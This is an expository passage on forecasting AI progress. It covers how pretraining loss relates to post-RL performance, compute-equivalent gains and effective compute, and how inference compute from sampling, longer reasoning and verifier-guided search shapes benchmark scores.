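Shen and colleagues repeated the test on text with a model of about 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages, and kept 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning on worked solutions and the same RL on mathematics problems. As in the earlier test, checkpoints with lower loss scored higher after RL, the link tightened as RL compute grew, and the slope rose with the number of tokens.

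This is some evidence that the result is not specific to chess. But all 14 checkpoints come from a single training run, in which loss falls as the number of tokens grows, so the test cannot separate the effect of lower loss from that of longer training.

The largest models in this kind of experiment come from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They ran RL on more than 50,000 mathematics problems with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their law is

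log(failure rate) = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N_0/N)

C is RL compute, and the failure rate is the share of test problems that the model gets wrong. The paper calls this rate "test loss", but it is a different measure from pretraining loss, which is a cross-entropy. The coefficient k measures how quickly a model improves as RL compute increases. If k were 0.1, ten times the RL compute would multiply the failure rate by 10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79, a cut of about a fifth. E(N) sets the starting level for each model size.

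Larger models improved faster, but with diminishing returns. Under the formula, k reaches half its maximum when N equals N_0, 80% when N is four times N_0, and 90% when N is nine times N_0. In the Qwen models, the gains shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model at first beat the 72-billion-parameter one for the same compute because it could take more training steps. A fit to the models up to 32 billion parameters predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's rate of improvement well. A law of the same form also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

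These results support the idea that better base models gain more from RL, but only indirectly, because Tan and colleagues used model size as the predictor and did not measure pretraining loss. Larger models within a family probably have lower loss, but size is a poor guide to scores after RL across families. The largest Llama model reached about 50% on the test problems and the largest Qwen model about 59%, although they are almost the same size. In an earlier version of the paper, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) also report that RL on mathematics brought only marginal gains in code and science, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Any law of this kind predicts scores on the kinds of task used in RL training, which is not enough to forecast general capability.

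### When more pretraining stops helping

If loss predicts the result of RL, more pretraining should keep improving that result for as long as it lowers the loss. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) found in *EvoLM* that the improvement can stop sooner. They trained more than 100 models from scratch, most with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters, then put them through general pretraining, further pretraining on mathematics, SFT and RL. For the 1-billion-parameter models, both general and mathematical scores rose strongly up to 80 billion tokens of general pretraining and then nearly leveled off. On mathematics problems after SFT, majority-vote accuracy over 16 answers rose from 8% at 20 billion tokens to 15% at 80 billion, but only to 17% at 320 billion.

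Shen and colleagues see no conflict here, because loss falls more slowly as training goes on, so scores that depend on loss should also rise more slowly. This seems to explain only part of the slowdown. With the published Chinchilla constants, going from 20 billion to 80 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.17 nats, and going from 80 billion to 320 billion lowers it by another 0.12. The second drop is about two-thirds the size of the first, but the gain in score fell from seven points to two. One possible reason is that every model got the same later training on 42 billion tokens of mathematics, which may have evened out some of the differences between them.

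The table compares five of these base models. Qi and colleagues measured the scores, the percentages of mathematics problems solved with a single answer. The losses are predictions from the published Chinchilla constants and cover only the general pretraining. Since the constants come from a different corpus, only the order of the losses means much.

| Base model (parameters, tokens) | Predicted loss | Score after SFT | Score after SFT and RL |
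| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion, 80 billion | 2.41 | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| 1 billion, 160 billion | 2.34 | 12.8 | 17.5 |
| 1 billion, 320 billion | 2.29 | 14.1 | 20.1 |
| 4 billion, 80 billion | 2.27 | 11.3 | 15.7 |
| 4 billion, 160 billion | 2.21 | 22.0 | 27.8 |

The model with the lowest predicted loss did best by a wide margin, as expected if loss matters. But the 4-billion-parameter model with 80 billion tokens did worst, despite having the second-lowest predicted loss. Qi and colleagues conclude that extra size helps only once a model has seen enough data. The 4-billion-parameter model was already last after SFT, and RL added between 4.4 and 6.0 points to every model, so RL did not cause the anomaly. Five models are too few to overturn a law, especially when their losses are predicted rather than measured, but a forecaster relying on predicted loss would have ranked this model second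 instead of last.

The mathematics stage had a larger effect than any of this. After SFT, a 1-billion-parameter model without it solved 6% of a set of grade-school problems. A model trained on 42 billion tokens of mathematics, plus 8 billion of general text to limit forgetting, solved 21%. RL also improved models more when they had trained on more mathematics. But the mathematics stage made the models slightly worse on general language tasks, so a forecaster tracking a general measure would have seen a small decline while the models were becoming much better at mathematics and more responsive to RL.

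In other work, more pretraining made results worse. According to Qi and colleagues, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) found that beyond some point, longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to later changes in its weights and more likely to forget what it knew. Such a model could have a lower pretraining loss than an earlier checkpoint and still do worse after fine-tuning, which would reverse the ranking that weak and partial decoupling rely on. The 1-billion-parameter models in *EvoLM* showed a milder effect, with some of their scores on tasks outside mathematics falling when general pretraining went beyond 160 billion tokens.

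The chess models kept improving with more pretraining throughout the range Shen and colleagues tested. Extra data lowers loss much faster in chess than in ordinary text (the exponent on data is 0.68, compared with 0.28 in the Chinchilla law), so chess models may reach the point of excessive pretraining later than language models do. It is unknown whether developers of frontier models ever reach that point.

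### Misleading scores before RL

Someone who doubts that loss is useful might instead test models just before RL and assume that the best performer will stay ahead. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, checked this assumption using more than a million GPU hours. They took existing models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba with up to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned them in many ways, trained them with RL, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks.

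Scores before RL did not reliably predict scores after it. In one set of experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RL. Fine-tuning for eight passes over the same data instead of two gave better scores before RL but visibly worse ones afterward. Fine-tuning only on short solutions also raised scores quickly, but RL then improved them less. For one Qwen model, heavier fine-tuning greatly raised the score before RL but lowered the score after it.

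Two other measurements predicted results better than ordinary accuracy did. One was the fine-tuned model's loss on held-out reasoning examples, which rose when a model had memorized its training data. The other was pass@64. When the team varied the amount of fine-tuning data and the number of passes over it, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.75 for Llama and 0.78 for Mistral using ordinary accuracy, and between 0.90 and 0.95 using either alternative.

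This evidence counts both for and against a link between pretraining loss and results after RL. Every fine-tuned version of the Llama model had the same pretraining loss, so that loss could not have predicted the differences in their results after RL. But loss on held-out fine-tuning examples, measured just before RL, predicted those differences well when the models were fine-tuned on the same dataset. It was not useful for comparing models fine-tuned on different datasets, because each dataset had its own held-out examples and the losses were not comparable. Pass@64 still predicted results across datasets, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98.

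A small difference in how developers finish pretraining can also matter more than the usual measures suggest. Developers normally lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, toward the end of a run. Qi and colleagues compared a model that had completed a 40-billion-token run with a checkpoint taken at 40 billion tokens from a longer run, before its learning rate had come down fully. They scored 49.4% and 49.1% on general language tasks. After identical fine-tuning, they solved 18.0% and 9.4% of the easiest problems in a mathematics benchmark within 16 tries. (For their own mathematics test, Shen and colleagues lowered the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, which avoids this problem.)

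Models with the same pretraining loss can also perform differently on downstream tasks, as Liu and colleagues reported in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) cites that work as a reason to consider more than loss when choosing a checkpoint, and reports a similar finding in robots. During pretraining on demonstrations, a robot's average success rate often kept rising after its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts (pass@k at large k) had begun to fall. The robot was becoming more reliable in situations it could already handle but losing its occasional successes in hard ones. When two checkpoints had similar average success rates, the one with the higher pass@k at large k generally did better after further training.

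### Why coverage connects loss to RL

Coverage, the probability that a model gives to good answers, can explain much of this evidence. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which Shen and colleagues cite for the theory, argues that coverage determines whether RL and repeated sampling can succeed, and proves that next-token prediction implicitly improves coverage.

Cross-entropy can miss differences in coverage because it is an average. Suppose every problem has exactly one good solution, 1,000 tokens long. Model P has a loss of 0.005 nats per token on every solution, or 5 nats in total, so it gives each solution a probability of e^−5 ≈ 0.7%. Model Q has the same average loss, but it gives the solutions to half the problems a probability of 1. On the other half, its loss is 0.01 nats per token, or 10 nats in total, so it gives each solution a probability of about 0.005%.

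Both models have the same average loss. On a single try, Q solves 50% of the problems and P solves 0.7%. With 1,000 tries per problem, P solves 99.9% and Q about 52%. RL with many attempts per problem could improve P on almost every problem. It could improve Q very little, because Q always succeeds on half the problems and almost never on the rest, and a group of attempts that all get the same reward provides no learning signal. Neither the loss nor single-try accuracy would have shown that P was the better starting point for RL.

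Next-token training still tends to improve coverage, because a model's loss on a whole solution is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives that solution, and this loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. If the average loss on whole solutions is K nats, the share of solutions with a probability below 1/M can be at most K/ln M. With K = 5 and M = 1,000, that share is at most about 72%. If training lowers K to 1, the maximum falls to about 14%. A low enough loss therefore rules out poor coverage, although two models with the same loss can differ in coverage.

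This guarantee applies only to the kinds of solution that appear in the text, so we can infer little about coverage of difficult proofs from a low average loss on web pages. It also weakens as solutions get longer. At 10,000 tokens, a loss of 0.005 nats per token adds up to 50 nats, and the simple bound above then guarantees nothing for any practical number of tries.

The chess results fit this account. Before RL, pretraining loss explained 77% of the variance in pass@1 and 89% in pass@16, so it tracked success within 16 tries more closely than success on the first. Since all the models were trained on the same kind of data with the same recipe, models with similar loss were unlikely to differ much in coverage. Kang and colleagues varied the fine-tuning instead, and found that pass@64 predicted results after RL much better than the ordinary score did.

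A developer can measure an existing model's pass@k at large k directly and does not need to infer coverage from loss. Forecasters cannot measure models that have not been trained yet, but loss is one of the few properties of a future base model that they can project. That projection helps predict results after RL only if they also make assumptions about the model's training data, the recipe for later training and the amount of RL.

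## The case for converting every gain into effective compute

One way to handle those assumptions is to combine them into a single number, effective compute. Supporters of this approach use compute as the only input and treat RL, better prompts, tools and longer reasoning as multipliers on it. If reasoning training makes a model as capable as an ordinary model with ten times the pretraining compute, they multiply its compute by ten. Forecasters can then keep the old curve from compute to capability and project only the multiplier. The AI Futures Model, one of the newer timeline models, also uses a quantity of this kind.

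The multiplier is called the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), and

effective compute = CEG × training compute

A model with 10^26 operations of training and a CEG of 10 has an effective compute of 10^27.

Forecasters can also keep using loss to predict capability if they convert gains into effective compute. Ten times the compute would take Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to about 1.86, so a forecaster could treat a reasoning model with a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 10 and a base loss of 1.94 as an ordinary model with a loss of 1.86, and read its capability off the old curve. If every reasoning model had the same CEG, this would be weak decoupling, and one correction would be enough to restore the link between loss and capability. The case therefore depends on how stable the CEG is.

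### Post-training gains before reasoning models

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, developed the measure for techniques that developers apply after pretraining. These techniques improve different tests, and nobody can say how ten points on a mathematics test compare with ten points on a knowledge quiz. The team chose training compute as a common currency because scaling laws tie it closely to general capability. Their calculation has four steps:

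1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate C', the compute that a model without the technique would need to score p*.
4. Divide. The CEG is C'/C.

In principle, every model involved should split its compute optimally between parameters and data. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results from other papers, which mostly gave them lower bounds.

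Their estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, shows how this works. Google trained its PaLM models on the same number of tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size. On grade-school word problems, the prompt raised the 62-billion-parameter model's score more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model did. Since 540/62 ≈ 9, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was about 9. But the largest PaLM was trained on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and inflated the CEG. When the team repeated the estimate with newer models, the gains were smaller.

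The same method can express extra inference compute as an equivalent increase in training compute. A 300-million-parameter version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming model, beat a 9-billion-parameter version when the smaller one generated a million samples per problem and the larger one a thousand. The larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train, so a thousandfold increase in sampling improved performance more than a hundredfold increase in training compute.

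| Technique | CEG | One-time cost (share of pretraining) | Cost per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; no significant gain in translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Rating 100 candidate solutions with a trained verifier | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
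| An agent that searches a tree of possible actions (LATS) | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other language tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques the team surveyed had a CEG above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of pretraining. Large gains from cheap later training therefore predate o1, and a forecaster who tracked only pretraining in 2023 would have missed some of them.

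### Epoch AI's estimate for early reasoning models

In August 2025, Epoch AI applied the method to reasoning models. It fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, to predict a benchmark score from pretraining compute. It then paired a reasoning model with its probable non-reasoning counterpart, used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute would match the reasoning model's score, and divided that estimate by the counterpart's compute.

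Suppose the fitted curve is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−1.2(x − 25)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute. An ordinary model with 10^25 operations scores 50%. If its reasoning counterpart scores 77%, the curve reaches that score at x ≈ 26, so the equivalent run is 10^26 operations and the CEG is about 10. The estimate is less stable near the top of the curve. A score of 95% gives a CEG of about 280, and a score of 97% gives about 790, so two more points on the test nearly triple the answer.

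Epoch AI found that o1 at its high reasoning setting had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of roughly 9 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. It repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests and with other OpenAI reasoning models. It considers the comparison of o3 with GPT-4o the most speculative, because OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1.

Epoch AI also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. The comparison works only if 3.7 is essentially 3.5 with some reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks this is plausible because Anthropic describes 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded 3.5. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10, and were broadly similar to those for OpenAI's models.

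Because 3.7 has both modes, this pair also allows a rough split between training and thinking. Moving from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking gives the gain from reasoning training, and dividing the full gain by that number leaves the gain from longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. For a total CEG of 10, an equal split would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 even without extended thinking, so some of the gain that this method credits to training comes from longer answers. (The philosopher Toby Ord reads the Claude data as giving longer thinking more of the credit.)

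Another bias lowers the estimate instead. Successive GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, so their scores probably rose faster than compute alone would have raised them. That makes the fitted curve too steep and the equivalent run too small. In the invented example, a slope of 2 instead of 1.2 would cut the CEG from 10 to 4. Epoch AI acknowledges that this bias may have led it to underestimate the gain from reasoning.

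The method needs many models from one family with known training compute, and few families qualify. DeepSeek's models gave too few data points to fit a curve. A comparison of V3 and R1 would also be hard to interpret, because DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1.

The figure of "about 10" is therefore an estimate for a few models on science and mathematics tests, and it could be roughly ten times too high or too low. It is still good evidence that the gain was large on those tests.

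### Different gains on different tasks

A single multiplier works best if reasoning training raises all scores the way more pretraining does. Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on the benchmarks in its collection. On about 10% of the benchmarks, the reasoning models did essentially no better, which means a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 1. On most of the others, they scored more than five percentage points higher.

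Two of the tests with little or no gain were GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a fiction-writing test. Epoch AI suggests developers find it harder to train for tasks like these, since no program can easily check whether a story is engaging. But it is hard to predict which tasks will benefit. On AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers, o1 and several other reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, which had a reputation for good writing and was probably trained with more compute.

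The multiplier also varies among tests on which scores improve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the CEG was four times as high on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. The multiplier can also fall below 1. R1-Zero scored lower than its base model on the instruction-following test that DeepSeek used, so a smaller base model might have matched R1-Zero.

Suppose a reasoning model has a CEG of 40 in mathematics, 10 in science and 1 in fiction. The geometric mean is about 7, and a forecaster who used it would predict the wrong score in all three subjects. No amount of ordinary pretraining would produce this profile, because more pretraining would improve the fiction too. The average also depends on the choice of tests. Tasks with short, checkable answers are overrepresented in benchmarks, and reasoning models do best on them, so an average over benchmarks probably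 overstates the gain in ordinary work. Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by using a multiplier measured on the kind of work they want to predict, such as programming, but the same model then has a separate effective compute for each kind of work.

### Gains that depend on the length of the answer

Training compute is fixed once a model is finished, but a reasoning model's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) changes with how many reasoning tokens it uses. In Epoch AI's comparison, versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with larger token budgets tended to have higher CEGs. A forecast of 10^27 effective compute is therefore incomplete unless it includes the token budget per answer.

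Models with equal effective compute can also cost very different amounts to run. If a developer uses ten times as much pretraining compute and scales parameters and data equally, the model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each token costs about 3.2 times as much. According to Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking wrote 20 to 60 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with extended thinking accounting for a factor of 10 to 20. If the two models are the same size, each answer costs 20 to 60 times as much. Converting gains into effective compute matches models by score but omits this difference in running cost, which matters for forecasting how widely people will use them.

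### Gains that grow with scale

Effective compute is simplest when an improvement shifts the whole curve sideways, so that the multiplier is the same at every scale. Suppose instead that an old method gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute and a new one gains 15. At 10^25 operations, they score 50 and 65. The old method would need 1.5 tenfold increases in compute to reach 65, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 10^1.5 ≈ 32. At 10^26, the scores are 60 and 80, so the CEG is 10^2 = 100, about three times as large even though neither method has changed.

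The definition becomes ambiguous as well. Davidson and colleagues point out that one could also define the gain as the compute the new method saves. At 10^25 operations, the new method could match the old score of 50 with a tenth of the compute, so the same improvement counts as 32 under the first definition and 10 under the second. The two definitions agree only when the curves are parallel.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the compute saved by some of the most important improvements in pretraining depends on how much compute is used. They replace the single multiplier with a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) operations to match the old method with C. They trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced in language modeling. Excluding the part of the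 loss that no model can remove, loss fell as compute to the power −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. This implies that f(C) grows as C to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093 ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, the team estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times over LSTMs. Two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale: the move to Transformers, and the better split between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced. The estimate is fragile because it extrapolates a long way from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction moves the total to anywhere between 485 and 35,860 times.

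The apparent rate of progress then depends on the baseline architecture. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The series has a multiplier that grows by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays constant at about 2 when compared with ordinary Transformers.

It is not known whether the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from RL also grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that it probably does, since RL needs some initial successes and small models level off sooner, but adds that nobody has produced a clean function relating the CEG of RL to training compute. Chess experiments by Shen and colleagues also suggest that it does, since pretraining changed the slope of the later RL curve as well as its starting height. If the pattern holds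 for frontier models, a CEG of 10 measured on GPT-4o would be too low for a much larger base model, and a forecaster would have to project the CEG and the compute together.

Gains from separate improvements may also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual changes to a small model and predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but the changes together gave only 7.9 times. A forecaster who multiplies separate CEGs for RL, tools and better prompts could overestimate the total in the same way. Estimating the gain from the whole package at once, as Epoch AI did for o1, avoids this error.

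### Equivalent runs that cannot exist

A large CEG can describe a pretraining run that no developer could carry out, in which case the equivalent run is only a point on an extrapolated curve. Epoch AI notes that there is not enough pretraining data for a frontier run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4, and that synthetic text would probably change how the results scale. A run with 100 times Grok 4's compute (5 × 10^28 operations) would need about 410 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, roughly 28 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3-Base.

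Effective compute is a unit for comparing gains, so a forecaster can use a figure even if nobody ever trains a model at that scale. But the figure depends on the scaling curve being right in a region where nobody can check it. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the performance of Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on scientific text, against the logarithm of compute. With majority voting, the line implied a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark. They judged some of these estimates implausibly high.

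Sometimes no pretraining run, however large, would match the gain. If an ordinary model levels off at 60% however much compute it gets and a reasoning model scores 78%, the CEG is undefined. Fitting an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100% would hide this, because the curve gives a finite CEG for every score below 100%. Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem with agents, which combine a language model with software that lets it browse the web, run code or store memories. A bare language model cannot do these things, so the team gave no CEG for many such systems. They also warn that a high CEG may mean only that extra pretraining doesn't help with the task.

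A measure of efficiency can miss a change in the best attainable score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark on which a score of 50% becomes cheaper every year while the best attainable score stays at 75%. The opposite case, in which the best attainable score rises, is the important one for RL. If RL lets models solve problems that no base model could, a multiplier on compute cannot represent that gain.

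### Whether a rough unit is better than none

Defenders of the conversion concede most of these points. Davidson and colleagues accept that individual estimates are noisy, but argue that many estimates together can still be informative, and that experiments can identify misleading ones for researchers to correct or exclude. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, acknowledges that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and misses how gains vary with scale, but uses the measure to keep the model simple enough to solve. GATE still treats training compute and inference compute as separate inputs when it predicts which tasks AI can automate.

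The best argument for tolerating the errors is that capability depends on the logarithm of compute. If effective compute grows 41-fold a year, a one-time gain that is wrong by a factor of 3 moves a predicted date by less than four months (ln 3/ln 41 ≈ 0.3 years). If it grows 8-fold a year, the date moves by about six months. Few forecasts of advanced AI are precise enough for that to matter. The argument doesn't apply to tasks for which the CEG is undefined, or to errors in the multiplier's growth rate, which accumulate.

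Gains can also be converted into a common unit other than compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale without assuming any relation between compute and capability. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o1-high has 2.28. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year, so o1-high's lead over GPT-4o equals about 11 months of frontier progress. By the same calculation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget is about five months ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

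This scale doesn't require a hypothetical pretraining run, but it shares some of effective compute's weaknesses. It gives each model a single number, and Claude models did better on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench than their numbers predicted. It also doesn't show how much capability a given investment in chips will buy. Forecasters who start from such investments have to relate capability to compute, which is the main reason to use effective compute despite its weaknesses.

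### How fast effective compute is growing

For a forecast, the multiplier's growth matters more than its present value. In 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the evidence on "software progress", its term for any reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. Most of the estimates it collected suggest that the required compute falls several-fold each year, but their error bars range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

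Epoch AI says that none of these estimates fully captures post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it. Figures for post-training itself are scarce. Epoch lists the CEGs from Davidson and colleagues, its own tenfold estimate for early reasoning models, and a threefold yearly gain from Anthropic, which Anthropic calls informal and does not explain. Only Anthropic's figure is a yearly rate. The tenfold estimate measures how far reasoning models moved the curve once, so it is of little use for predicting how much further RL will move it each year.

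Distillation also complicates the conversion, because researchers usually leave out the larger model's compute, which makes the distilled model look much more efficient. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models would look remarkably efficient by this measure, though they depended on the compute that went into R1. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets a developer reach existing capabilities with fewer resources but not reach higher ones, so the usual definition of effective compute no longer fully applies.

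The review's author guesses that software progress is about tenfold a year when all training compute is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, though he says the numbers might change from day to day. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 4.1-fold annual increase in training compute for notable models. At that rate, a millionfold increase in effective compute would take about 6.6 years with twofold annual software progress, 3.7 years with tenfold, and 2.6 years with 50-fold. These forecasts multiply the two rates, which assumes that they are independent. If much of the measured software progress comes from methods that work better at larger scale, a slowdown in training compute would slow software progress too, and both would delay the millionfold increase beyond the forecast.

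## The case for counting inference compute separately

Effective compute gives each model one number, but a reasoning model's score depends on how long it runs. The alternative is to treat capability as a curve that shows how the score rises with the inference compute used per task. Training determines the shape of the curve, and the user's choice of inference budget determines the score within it. Anyone who predicts a single score from pretraining loss must therefore state the inference budget they assume, and a forecaster has to project that budget as well as training compute.

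Suppose an older model scores 30% with 10,000 tokens per problem and gains 5 points each time the budget grows tenfold, while a newer model scores 35% and gains 15. The newer model leads by 5 points at 10,000 tokens and by 25 at a million. A forecaster who tested both models only at the smaller budget would measure a fifth of the progress found at the larger one.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual budgets, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, they raised the limit from the published 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Scores on that test,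 on advanced mathematics and on command-line tasks kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. Scores on some other benchmarks rose much less. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks.

The samples were small, with only 12 problems in the advanced mathematics test. In half the runs, the team told the model whether each submission was correct, and few real tasks provide such reliable feedback. But McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so a developer who tuned the setup to each benchmark could probably do better.

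On a curve of AI performance against inference spending, the expensive end shows what a well-funded group could do, and the cheap end shows what most people could afford. A forecast of when AI will first manage some task should therefore assume a much larger inference budget than a forecast of when businesses will routinely use AI for that task.

### Training compute and search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) made an early measurement of how training and inference compute trade off. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. The same trained network plays better if it searches more, so Jones could vary the two kinds of compute separately.

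On a 9 × 9 board, Jones varied the search tree from 1 to 512 positions and rated the players by their results against one another. Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as search increased, so extra search eventually stopped helping. A network trained with ten times as much compute consistently needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to the minimum of a single position. Jones had thought of search as using much less compute than training, so he was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His later explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

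Hex is an unusually favorable case for trading training compute against inference compute, because the program has the exact rules and can always determine who has won. A language model often has no way to check its answer. If language models had one stable exchange rate, as Hex does, forecasters could convert inference into effective compute and keep a single number.

### Repeated sampling and voting

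*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the simplest way to use more inference compute on a language model, sampling many independent answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of repairs to real software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, it solved 56% at least once, while the best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. On competition programming, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model went from solving 0.02% of problems with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

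Repeated sampling doesn't help when a model has almost no chance of producing a good answer. Eight Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved no competition programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code.

For most models and tasks, pass@k roughly followed

pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b)

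where a and b are fitted constants, both negative when pass@k rises with k. Plotted against the logarithm of k, the curves of models from one family had about the same shape but started at different points. If a small model needs ten times as many samples as a larger relative to reach 20%, it also needs about ten times as many to reach 60%. This resembles the regular trade-off in Hex, and is the best evidence here for a fixed exchange rate.

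However, the rate varies by task. With equal inference compute, Llama 3 8B had a higher pass@k than Llama 3 70B on three sets of math problems, but the 70B model almost always did better on competition programming.

All these results assume that someone can recognize a correct answer. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000. When a majority vote or a reward model, which scores each answer, was used to choose a single answer, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. These methods leveled off at around 100 samples.

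Some of the rise in pass@k may also be luck, because MATH answers are short and the test checks only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had correctly answered grade-school problems, and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. But lucky guesses probably explain more of the rise for a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, whose MATH score went from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000.

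### Longer reasoning

A network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation and lets later steps build on earlier ones. The model can also correct earlier mistakes within a long answer, which it cannot do across independent samples. Reasoning models learn through RL to write long answers of this kind.

Inference compute also has diminishing returns. In the data on Claude models that Toby Ord analyzed, scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of tokens. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs abstract reasoning tests, writes in the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that scores typically level off as thinking time increases. McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier studies that found very long attempts can lower accuracy.

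A model can also fill its context window (the limited amount of text it can take in at once). For their longest runs, McFadyen and colleagues had the model replace earlier parts of the attempt with a summary, a technique called compaction.

### Search guided by a verifier

Search can direct compute toward promising attempts if something can tell which ones are promising. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, trained a verifier to judge partial solutions by estimating how likely each was to end in a correct answer. They used it to search for solutions to 500 MATH problems with a version of Google's PaLM 2 model, in three ways:

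- Best-of-N writes N complete solutions and chooses the answer whose solutions have the highest total score.
- Beam search scores solutions while the model is still writing them. With 16 beams and a width of 4, the model writes 16 first steps, keeps the best 4, writes 4 continuations of each, and repeats.
- Lookahead search writes a few steps further before it scores each step, which should make the score more accurate but costs more.

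Beam search did best with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew toward 256 samples, and it often fell behind best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other two with the same budget. Stronger optimization for a high score exploited more of the verifier's mistakes. Some of the resulting solutions ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, and others were only a step or two long.

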